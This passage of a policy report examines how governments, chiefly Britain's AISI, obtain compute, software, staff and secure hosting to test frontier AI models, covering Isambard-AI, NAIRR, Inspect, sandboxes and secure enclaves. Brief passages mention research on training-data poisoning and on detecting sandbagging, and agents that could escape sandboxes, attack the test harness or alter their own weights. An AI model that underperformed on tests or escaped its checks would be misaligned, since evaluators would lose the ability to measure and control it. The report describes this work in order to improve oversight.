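In one project, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Hazell reports that a senior DSIT official cited this study in June 2026 as an example of AISI's work on the machine. The conference programme also includes an AISI talk on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. The researchers set up a game in which one team tried to detect sandbagging by models that another team had prepared. They tried ten detection methods and found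 that current ones may be unreliable. The more effective methods needed deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack.

These are sensible uses for a public supercomputer. Poisoning a model's training data, for example, requires control over the training, which an ordinary API account doesn't give. But both are research projects, not tests of a new closed model before its release. AISI may well run such tests on Isambard-AI without publicising them, since DSIT listed "the evaluation of foundation models" among the purposes of AISI's track. However, the examples that officials and AISI staff have chosen to present do not show that Isambard-AI has made AISI's frontier tests independent of developers.

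### Fitting a large model onto the machine

To test a large open-weight model on Isambard-AI, AISI first has to fit it into the chips' memory. The weights consist of numbers called parameters, and the memory they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Distributed vLLM Inference*, a tutorial for Isambard-AI users, puts today's frontier models at around this size.

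A node on Isambard-AI has about 864 GB of memory, but only about 384 GB of it is the fast memory attached to the GPUs. The rest belongs to the general-purpose processors on the node's four chips, each of which has 120 GB, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. A 1,000 GB model therefore needs at least three nodes to fit in the fast memory.

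Three nodes have 1,152 GB of fast memory, which would leave about 150 GB for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. A test with hundreds of long agent runs would soon fill that. A fourth node would raise the spare memory to more than 500 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need six nodes. The tester could also fit the 8-bit model onto two nodes by keeping part of it in the slower memory, but the model would run more slowly.

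A language model consists of many layers, which process text in order. Engineers can divide a model between chips in two main ways. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of each layer's numbers and does part of the calculation, and the chips combine their results before the next layer begins. In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds different layers and passes its results to the next. With three nodes, a tester could give each node a third of the layers and split each layer among the node's four chips. The chips that need to communicate most would then be in the same node.

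Communication between nodes can slow a model down. The tutorial's example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights take up only about 70 GB. On one node, the Bristol engineers processed about 35,800 tokens a second, counting both input and output. When they split the model across two nodes, the speed fell to about 21,000 tokens a second, even with twice as many chips. They blame the communication between nodes, or possibly too few requests to keep eight chips busy. It would be better to run a separate copy of a model this small on each node, but a trillion-parameter model has to be split.

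The software settings also have to suit the test. The tutorial turns off the caching of earlier input, which makes the server more stable and does little harm in a speed test with short, random prompts. But it would slow the hacking test badly, because about 97% of that test's tokens would otherwise be cached input. Testers also have to keep up with vLLM, the software that runs the model. It has a new release about every two weeks, and a newly released model may need an even newer, experimental version.

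Isambard-AI is big enough to hold about 450 copies of a trillion-parameter model, with each copy spread across three nodes. A government laboratory with a single four-chip server couldn't hold one copy in fast memory.

### The American research resource

The closest American equivalent to AIRR is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Under a 2020 law, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, and the White House science office formed a task force to work out how to build it. The task force finished in April 2023, and the two agencies launched a two-year pilot in January 2024. According to NSF, the resource has since supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, with help from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners.

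Judged by the number of chips, the pilot was originally about the same size as Isambard-AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's original computing power at 3.77 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), about as much as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Isambard-AI's advertised figure is more than five times as high, at 21 exaFLOPS, but the two figures count calculations differently. CSET counted them at 16-bit precision, and Isambard-AI's figure implies about five times as much power per chip, although the GH200's GPU is of the same generation as the H100.

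Researchers could use only a small part of this power. The time the pilot had set aside for AI projects on its named machines allowed for about 3.2 × 10^24 calculations, or roughly ten days of everything running at full speed. CSET thought this would be enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

When CSET counted the NAIRR pilot's capacity in April 2024, about 87.5% came from one machine, the Energy Department's Summit, which was due to close that October. The rest was equivalent to only about 625 H100s. Other contributors have joined since, so these figures don't show what NAIRR has now. NSF's list of contributions is a poor guide too, since in July 2026 it still included time on Summit.

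NSF was then turning the pilot into a permanent service. It had invited proposals for an Operations Center, which would keep working with technology companies and give startups and small businesses more ways to take part.

NAIRR is mainly for researchers and students. NSF describes its users as "the research and education communities" and doesn't mention CAISI. NSF does list NIST, which houses the centre, as a contributor of expertise on testing and risk management. CAISI could perhaps work with academics who have NAIRR time, but nothing in NSF's description entitles it to time of its own. For its test of GLM-5.2, at least, the centre used cloud servers instead.

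The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR's secure branch, which lets researchers work on sensitive data, such as health records, without exposing it. The branch is not meant for testing dangerous models, and a system that protects patients' privacy well may not be secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights.

### Donations from AI companies

Some of what NAIRR offers comes from the companies whose models a government might want to test. Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service, along with access to leading models, including OpenAI's. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, $24 million of it in computing on its cloud platform. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, plus up to $250,000 in access for universities that serve minority students. Anthropic offered API access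 to ten researchers working on climate change.

How much this compromises a test depends on what the company gives. Credits for OpenAI's models work only on models that OpenAI hosts, so a researcher who uses them to test those models saves money but remains as dependent on the company as any other customer. A researcher could use Nvidia's cloud platform to run another company's open-weight model. Nvidia would have less reason to care about the result, though it makes language models too. Microsoft's credits could pay for either kind of test.

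The companies made these promises during the pilot and don't have to repeat them. When the credits ran out, an agency that relied on donated computing would have to request more from a company it tests. A government could avoid this by paying the normal price for the same services under a contract, though the supplier would still be a private company.

AIRR relies less on gifts, because the British government pays for the machines. But DSIT wants private partners to help design, build and perhaps operate future ones, while the state keeps strategic control. If one of those partners also developed frontier models, AISI would have to check what the partner could see and whether it could interrupt a test.

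### Europe's shared machines and the Energy Department's laboratories

European countries pool money for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which also supports "AI factories", supercomputing centres that help researchers and companies develop AI. Britain is a member, and DSIT reports that British researchers and businesses already use some of the partnership's machines. Outsiders with suitable projects can therefore use them, but a regulator would need more than this kind of access.

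The European Commission represents the EU in the partnership, so it is well placed to ask for computing time for its AI Office. It is unclear whether the office has a reserved share, how soon it could start an urgent test or which centres could protect an unreleased model. To test closed models, the office can instead order the developer to provide access at a minimum speed. A public machine would be more useful for testing open-weight models, especially if the office wanted to fine-tune them.

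The US Energy Department has some of the world's largest research computers. Under the NAIRR pilot, it offered time on Summit and on the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, a set of experimental AI machines that includes one designed for inference. Applicants for Summit needed a project that would use at least 20% of the machine, which had more than 27,500 GPUs. A tester running one large model on a few hundred tasks might not have qualified.

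The department's laboratories may be better suited to secret tests than to ordinary ones. Some of them work on nuclear weapons and have long experience of classified computing. Most are also federally funded research and development centres, and Liu wants an organisation of this type to check the government's classified assessments. CAISSI belongs to a different department, though, so it would presumably need an agreement with the laboratory on how much computing time it gets, how soon it gets it and which staff may see the results.

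| Computer | Who controls access | Official tester's right to time | How soon a test could start | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and other AIRR machines | DSIT and UKRI; AISI for its own track | Yes, for AISI, but the amount isn't stated | Perhaps at once on AISI's track; a month or more through an ordinary call | Machines shared with other users; DSIT promises AISI a "trusted" environment |
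| New £750 million AIRR machine | DSIT | Probably the same as above | Early 2028 at the earliest | The host may have until December 2028 to obtain certificates |
| NAIRR | NSF and its partners | None stated for CAISSI | Unclear | A separate branch for sensitive research data |
| EuroHPC machines and AI factories | EuroHPC and the host centres | Unclear for the AI Office | Unclear | Probably varies by centre |
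| Energy Department laboratories | The department and its laboratories | Unclear for CAISSI | Depends on an agreement | Some have classified facilities |
| Rented cloud servers | The cloud company | Set by contract | Quickly, if the contract reserves capacity | Depends on the company and the contract |

### Whether research computers suit urgent tests

A research supercomputer can be poorly suited to an urgent, confidential test. Its managers usually want to keep it busy and share it fairly, so users submit proposals, wait for a decision and then join a queue. DSIT calls Britain's past system "too often slow and fragmented" and says it prioritised keeping the machines busy over results.

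AIRR's ordinary routes are still too slow for a test before a model's release. UKRI's *AIRR Innovator Route* closed to applications on January 16, 2026, and projects could start between February 16 and March 13, one to two months later. Testers may have less than a week with an unreleased model. The University of Bristol has since automated part of the process. Its *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* reports that AIRR's online portal can set up accounts and storage in seconds, but only after someone has approved the project.

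Applying for computing time can also reveal a secret test. Independent panellists judge proposals submitted to AIRR's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a call for scientific projects, and a good proposal would have to describe the test to them. NAIRR publishes details of which AI projects have time on which machines, so a developer could learn that a test was coming even if the tasks themselves stayed secret.

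AISI's dedicated track largely resolves these objections, because AISI can approve its own projects. The main drawback of reserving chips is that they may stand idle between tests. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 1% of Isambard-AI is worth about $1.4 million a year. To avoid wasting this capacity, other researchers could use the chips for jobs that can be paused when AISI needs them back. UKRI's terms already allow for something similar, though there may be little time for advance notice if a developer gives AISI only a few days with a model.

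A tester could also rent cloud servers, as CAISSI appears to have done. DSIT sees cloud services as a good source of extra capacity at busy times, "particularly for inference", which is what most tests need. It sees its supercomputers as mainly for training and other work that requires many chips to communicate closely. By this reasoning, AISI should use Isambard-AI for fine-tuning and training experiments and could rent servers for many of its other tests of open-weight models.

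A small British trial suggests that rented capacity can be arranged quickly. The UK government's *Cloud access call* was open to small and medium-sized companies for a week in July 2026, with successful applicants due to start in August. Each project could receive up to £400,000 in cloud credits. At $3 per chip-hour and about $1.30 to the pound, the full amount would pay for seven or eight hacking tests of the size described earlier. AISI couldn't have applied, but a standing account of this kind would let a public tester start even sooner, if the cloud company had promised to keep chips available.

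Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, argues against depending on foreign suppliers. He cites Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and says that anyone who rents AI from abroad leaves someone else with "the off switch". This is a good reason for Britain to want models it can run itself, but a weaker reason to build computers for testing. If a foreign cloud company cut AISI off, AISI could keep testing on a British machine, but only with models whose weights it already had.

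The next British machine is designed more for inference. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets out plans for a £750 million AIRR supercomputer, with a first phase in early 2028 and full service in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT will decide who may use it. The machine will combine established hardware with new types of inference chip, and the first £150 million of the budget will go on the new chips. These could make tests cheaper, but testers would have to check that a model performs as well on them as on the hardware its developer recommends.

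DSIT is considering whether potential hosts have two security certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028. The first phase could therefore run for most of a year before the host has both. This may be acceptable for open-weight models, but a developer asked to hand over closed weights would probably want better protection from the first day.

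## Evaluation software, staff and budgets

AISI can make good use of its time on Isambard-AI because it already has testing software and staff who know how to use it. Both cost far less than a supercomputer. Other governments can copy most of the software for free, but they have to find their own staff.

### How Inspect runs a test

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. It develops the software with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, divides a test (a "task") into three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, each with a prompt (the "input") and a correct answer or grading guidance (the "target"). The solver produces an answer to each prompt, and the scorer compares that answer with the target.

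For a simple quiz, the solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. A capture-the-flag exercise needs an agent, and Inspect includes a standard one. In one example from the documentation, the agent can run shell commands and Python code, has three tries at submitting the flag and must stop after 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. Another line of code sets the sandbox to a Docker container, a packaged computing environment kept apart from the rest of the machine. The main definition of such a test takes about 20 lines.

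Inspect logs every run, and testers can read each transcript step by step in a viewer. They can also scan transcripts for refusals, which helps them tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. They can set limits on tokens, time and cost, and retry a run that crashed.

Testers using Inspect name the model when they start a run, separately from the test's definition, so they can use the same file to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing one option. Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 model providers and can also run open-weight models on the tester's own machines. This makes it much easier to compare open and closed models. After testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests once its weights were public.

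Running the same file on two models can still produce an unfair comparison. Some scorers use a language model to grade open-ended answers, and by default that is the model being tested. Five models tested this way would have five different graders, and a lenient one could raise its own score. The documentation's example avoids this by specifying a separate grader.

The choice of agent can also affect a model's score. Inspect can run its own agent or an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. If every model uses the same agent, differences in the scores are more likely to come from the models. But a model may do better with the agent its developer built for it, so measuring the most each model can do may require several agents. Inspect makes both kinds of test easy to run, but testers still have to decide which one suits the government's question.

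AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made tests. A new institute could use them to start work within days, but because they are public, it would still have to write its own secret tests.

### The five layers around a test

On June 18, 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to what else a testing organisation has to build. AISI wrote that much of this work is "invisible, rarely documented" and that each serious team develops it from scratch. The Playbook divides the work into five layers, Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale, and links to the code where AISI has released it. Other organisations can copy one layer or the whole design.

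Evaluate is the testing framework, which in AISI's case is Inspect. Without a shared framework, each research team would write its own scripts, and two teams could get different scores for the same model because they set up the test differently. Building a good framework also takes time. Apollo Research gave up its own after a three-month trial of Inspect, and said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its own cloud testing platform on top of Inspect. A mistake in Inspect may therefore affect the results of every group that uses it. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, so AISI depends partly on outsiders to maintain it. But because the code is open, AISI could keep using and repairing it if Meridian Labs or the other contributors stopped work.

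Running an agent's commands in a sandbox, rather than directly on an office computer, reduces the risk that the agent will delete files, read passwords or attack other machines. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. It classifies isolation in three ways: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and which outside systems the agent can reach over a network. A test might need strong protection of the machine but some internet access, or weaker protection but no internet access.

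AISI provides three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose, the simplest, runs one or more containers. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as needed. Proxmox creates virtual machines, each with its own operating system, which are harder to escape from and suit the riskiest tests. All three rely on outside software that may have flaws AISI doesn't know about. AISI also worries that an agent could send back text designed to attack Inspect's own code, which runs outside the sandbox. A sandbox doesn't isolate the model itself, because a closed model usually runs on its developer's servers.

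Connect sits between AISI's researchers and the companies that provide the models, so the institute can record what its staff send to each provider and control what they spend. Without it, each researcher might hold separate passwords for each service, and nobody would have a complete record of which secret tasks had gone to which company.

The provider still controls its API on the other side of Connect. AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer* lists, as a possible duty, fixing problems in Inspect when a laboratory changes its API during a test of a frontier model. If AISI has less than a week with the model, a day of repairs takes up a large share of the testing time. Connect can't stop the provider from reading the requests or withdrawing the model, and its records can't prove which version of the model replied.

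Run is the platform researchers work on, including the machine, the data, the computing power and a way to turn research code into a working application. If researchers had to set all this up themselves, they would lose time, and one wrong setting could expose the tests. AISI's security engineering team builds safe default settings into the platform so that researchers don't have to choose between speed and security. The advertisement for software engineers lists experience with Amazon's cloud service or a similar one as useful but not required, which suggests that at least part of the platform runs on commercial servers. If so, AISI depends on a cloud company even for work that doesn't involve a closed model, and Amazon also develops AI models.

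Scale is the layer for hosting the largest open-weight models at what AISI calls "supercomputer-scale". Without it, AISI could still test a small open model on a single server, but would have to pay a company to run the largest ones. Even with enough chips, engineers still have to make the model run well on them, as the trillion-parameter example in the previous section showed.

AISI's core technology team maintains a hosting platform for this purpose, and its engineers add support for each new class of open-weight model. Of the five layers, Scale reduces AISI's dependence on developers the most, since AISI can run the model without sending anything to the company that made it. But the developer still decides whether and when to release the weights, and AISI doesn't make the chips or run the supercomputer.

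The Playbook will save other governments a good deal of engineering, but they will still need staff to decide how strong a sandbox should be and to update the hosting platform whenever a new type of model appears. These are continuing costs, mostly in salaries.

### What each government spends

AISI's *About* page lists funding of £66 million per financial year and, separately, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. AISI presumably doesn't pay for those machines out of the £66 million, so its funding understates what Britain spends on its capacity to test AI. DSIT's 2025–26 accounts report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. In May 2024, it had just over 30 technical researchers.

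The British government announced another £120 million for AISI in its October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money is spread over three years, it will add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the budget also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit will need people who can work out from an agent's records what it did, and AISI wants to hire the same people.

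AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to the government's computer systems. The loan makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a centre can't safely hire permanent staff with money that runs out after two years.

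The highest of the earlier estimates for a large hacking test, $200,000 in tokens, is just over 1% of CAISSI's funding for the year, so token costs shouldn't stop the centre from running tests like this. But a test made up of week-long tasks might cost $4 million for a single expensive model, which is more than a quarter of CAISSI's funding and about 5% of AISI's. CAISSI could afford few of these unless developers let it use their models free of charge, which would make it more dependent on them.

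Lawmakers have proposed increasing the centre's funding. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June, would provide $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better. The bill might also help the centre recruit by making it permanent in law.

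OpenAI and Anthropic list weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable in their documents, but none found by CAISSI, the American centre. This fits with AISI's larger staff, though CAISSI may have reported problems that the companies or the government kept secret. CAISSI's staff are widely considered some of the best technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. But the White House removed Collin Burns after four days and more recently asked staff for informal reports, which may put off candidates whom a higher salary would have attracted.

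The EU's AI Office is harder to compare with either institute because, as a regulator, it also needs lawyers and officials to write guidance, handle companies' documents and prepare fines. Its total headcount would be a poor measure of its ability to test models, which depends on staff who can design a test, keep it running and recognise a misleading result.

### How AISI pays its specialists

AISI avoids some of the civil service's usual limits on pay. Its software engineers are outside the Digital, Data and Technology pay framework, which sets salaries for many of the government's technical staff. They receive a base salary and a large "technical allowance".

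| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |

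At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, so it comes to only about 15% of total pay for an engineer at that level. Leading AI companies can still offer much more, especially in shares.

Pay for these specialists takes up a fairly small share of AISI's budget. If AISI had 100 technical staff, each earning £105,000, their salaries and pensions would cost about £12 million a year before payroll taxes, less than a fifth of its £66 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, grants, contractors and computing. At that rate, the new £120 million could pay for another 100 specialists for almost ten years, though recruiting them may be harder than paying them.

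AISI has therefore widened its search for staff. It may be able to hire people who don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, and some staff come on secondment from other employers. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there. Security checks still limit whom it can hire. Everyone needs basic clearance, AISI strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and some jobs require more.

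Many of these recruits come from the companies whose models AISI tests. Its engineers work with former employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People from these companies know how developers train and test models, which must help AISI get the best performance out of a model and ask the right questions. But some may have friends at their old employer, own its shares or hope to return. A government that refused to hire them would lose much of the available expertise, so it makes more sense to set rules on shareholdings and keep staff from testing their former employer's models.

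### Buying what the state doesn't have

A government that can't hire enough specialists can pay a company for the work. In early 2026, NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models for CAISI, a job that AISI's own engineers do under Scale. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST wanted suppliers that could set up newly released models quickly and provide a lot of computing power at short notice, and that would not keep the data.

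NIST also asked for "accurate and validated" results, because the company hosting a model can affect how well it performs. The company might store the weights at lower precision to save money, or make a mistake in the settings, and CAISI would then underestimate the model. CAISI can guard against this by repeating some of the developer's published tests, as it did with GLM-5.2, but that takes staff who know what to look for.

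Companies can also supply the test questions. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests and testing systems for public and private customers, published DualChem, its first benchmark with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas many existing tests use openly harmful requests.

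Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was differed a lot from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

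That finding is useful evidence about safeguards, but weaker evidence about how much the models would help a novice, which Scale AI also wanted to study. A novice may be unable to carry out the procedure even with a correct answer, and might still save weeks of reading with a partly wrong one. To measure how much a model helps, testers would have to watch people attempt the work with and without it.

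CAISI chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of security risks, while Scale AI contributed its experience of building tests. They signed a research agreement in February 2025 and published the first benchmark about 20 months later. Scale AI says it could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, with officials interpreting the results and making the decisions. The arrangement has given CAISI a specialised test that it might have struggled to build alone on $15 million a year. AISI has more of the expertise in-house. Its job advert *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, machine-learning researchers and others, and AISI is adding engineers to it.

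The main risk is that Scale AI also works for AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Scale AI therefore has a reason to avoid questions that would embarrass its customers or its part-owner. It also knows the benchmark's questions and answers, which it says it keeps private so that models can't learn the test. That information would be valuable to a developer that wanted a better score. Even without bad faith, an employee who had worked on the benchmark could reuse its ideas in training material for a client.

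CAISSI could reduce the risk by writing some of the questions itself and not showing them to Scale AI. If the two sets were equally difficult and a model did much worse on CAISSI's, the centre would have reason to suspect that the other questions had leaked. It could also have its own chemists regrade a sample of the answers. Both would cost far less than building the whole benchmark, but CAISSI would need at least a few chemists and engineers of its own.

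The European Commission has also turned to contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. The AI Office could have started from Inspect for free, but it would still need someone to adapt and maintain it. Hiring a contractor lets the office do this before it has recruited a full engineering team.

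The Commission's rules require it to check the commercial ties of the independent experts it appoints to evaluate a model. Applying the same checks to anyone who writes the tests would make sense, because a biased test can mislead even an independent evaluator. But a ban on suppliers that work for developers would exclude many of the most experienced ones. For most tests, the Commission could probably accept these suppliers if they disclosed their clients and let the AI Office inspect all their work. The case for a ban is stronger for secret tests, because the office might never discover a leak.

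Free credits from developers create a different dependence. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have promised another £200 million in credits for their own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. The lab is meant to protect the country from biological threats, so the companies' models may suit it well. If it also began to test those models, two-thirds of its announced resources would come from the companies it was testing.

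## Whether public bodies can test dangerous models safely

A government that tests dangerous models has to guard against both theft of the developer's weights from government machines and damage by agents outside their tests. Protection against one gives little protection against the other. For example, an agent can attack outsiders from a government's network even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

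Theft hardly matters for open-weight models, because the thief could download the same file, although a version that testers had fine-tuned for hacking would still be worth guarding. Agents can do harm whether or not the model they use has open weights.

### Why developers keep the weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. The thief could also keep the model indefinitely, because the developer couldn't revoke the copy the way it can close a customer's account.

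Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that most outside evaluators struggle to get frontier weights, and that those who succeed tend to have close ties to the developer. They know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of the weights so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret. Half of the paper's authors work at Google, which has its own weights to protect.

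*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which draws on consultations with 39 experts, identifies theft as one of seven security risks. An outside tester might also tamper with the model, find a way around its safeguards, expose information by accident, lose login details to an attacker, keep access after the test or learn enough to reconstruct some of the model's abilities. Google funded the study, which covers private evaluators but not government regulators. Most of the risks would apply to a government too, and a public machine that held several companies' weights would be a more tempting target than any one evaluator's account.

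### What a government host would need

The UK's technology department (DSIT), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have set up a joint research programme on this problem. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information dated January 29, asks companies and researchers how to protect model weights and other sensitive data in large AI computers. The eight research areas it proposes give a good idea of what a host would have to do.

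Before a developer sent its weights, it would want evidence that every part of the machine, from the chips to the software, was in an approved state. The host would need controls that stopped anyone from copying the weights, and a way to confirm that it was running exactly the version the developer had approved. It would also have to separate the system holding the weights from less trusted systems, such as a tester's sandbox, while letting text pass between them.

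The fast connections between chips, nodes and storage also need monitoring. A trillion-parameter model takes up at least three nodes on Isambard-AI, and an intruder in one node could use those connections to reach the others or to move data out. The remaining areas are encryption of data while the chips are using it, other cryptographic methods, records that help investigators trace a break-in, and defences against attempts to extract information about a model from its answers.

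The government asked respondents whether each technique was a concept, a prototype or ready to use, and whether it could be added to an existing machine instead of being built in from the start. The second question matters for Isambard-AI, which is already running and has many other users. DSIT could design more protection into its planned £750 million machine.

Responses were due by February 28, and the government said the responses would help shape technical pilots. Its stated aim is to make Britain a trusted place to develop and deploy frontier AI, so testing would be only one use of the results. The programme is a sensible start, but it doesn't show that any British machine is ready to hold a frontier developer's weights.

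### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave could reduce how much the developer and the tester need to trust each other. It is a protected computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer loads the weights, the tester loads the questions, and neither sees what the other has supplied.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to produce a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops.

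As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs an attestation, which is a report of these fingerprints. The developer and the tester each check that the report is recent, that it came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the software they agreed on. They send the weights and the questions over encrypted connections only after these checks pass. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

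Encryption wouldn't help if the agreed software copied the questions to the developer, so each side has to inspect the code. But the code that runs the model may contain the developer's trade secrets, and the code that analyses the answers may contain the tester's. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

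With an enclave, a tester no longer has to rely on a developer's promise not to log the test questions. The same paper cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data.

The tester and the developer still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the owner of the machine not to work together against them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that this kind of secrecy probably won't hold against every state-level attacker, so a developer might worry about a government host's own intelligence agencies as well as foreign ones. As one alternative, the board suggests a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

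### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, in place of one of its own. AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its secret questions. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

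Agreeing on the test, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation once the model and data were in the enclave.

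The trial showed that a state institute and an AI company could agree on a test and run it together under rules that the hardware helped enforce. But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side put a real secret at risk. The outside researcher could see the model's design, and Anthropic could see AISI's test code.

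Beers and Toner were probably too optimistic when they concluded that using the largest models would take a lot of engineering but that the fundamental research problems were solved. The trial's organisers wrote that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model, and that researchers still had to address this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that such methods had to become much more efficient before they would be practical for frontier models.

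*Double Blind Evals*, a November 2026 paper, reports a test in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased questions about subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A government body thus tested a company's closed model without, in principle, showing the company its questions.

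The secrecy had important limits, though. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system to check its fingerprint. Google's own service also verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the computer's owner, but in this test the computer's owner also owned the model. A government or another third party could solve that problem by hosting the enclave, if the developer trusted the hardware enough to send its weights there.

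The test was also far smaller than a test of a frontier model would be. Google's model ran on one H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would need 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe enclaves spread over many nodes as their next milestone.

Agents would add another difficulty, because they exchange text with a sandbox, perhaps for days. The enclave would have to let this text out safely or contain the sandbox too. Testers also change their scaffolds often, and it would slow them down if the developer had to approve each change. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that altered its own weights or test software, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But the system they describe takes fingerprints as the software loads, so it would have to repeat the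 check during the test.

Enclaves are therefore most useful today for secret question-and-answer tests of small closed models. The US agency NIST is also interested, and has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's secrets.

### The incident at AISI

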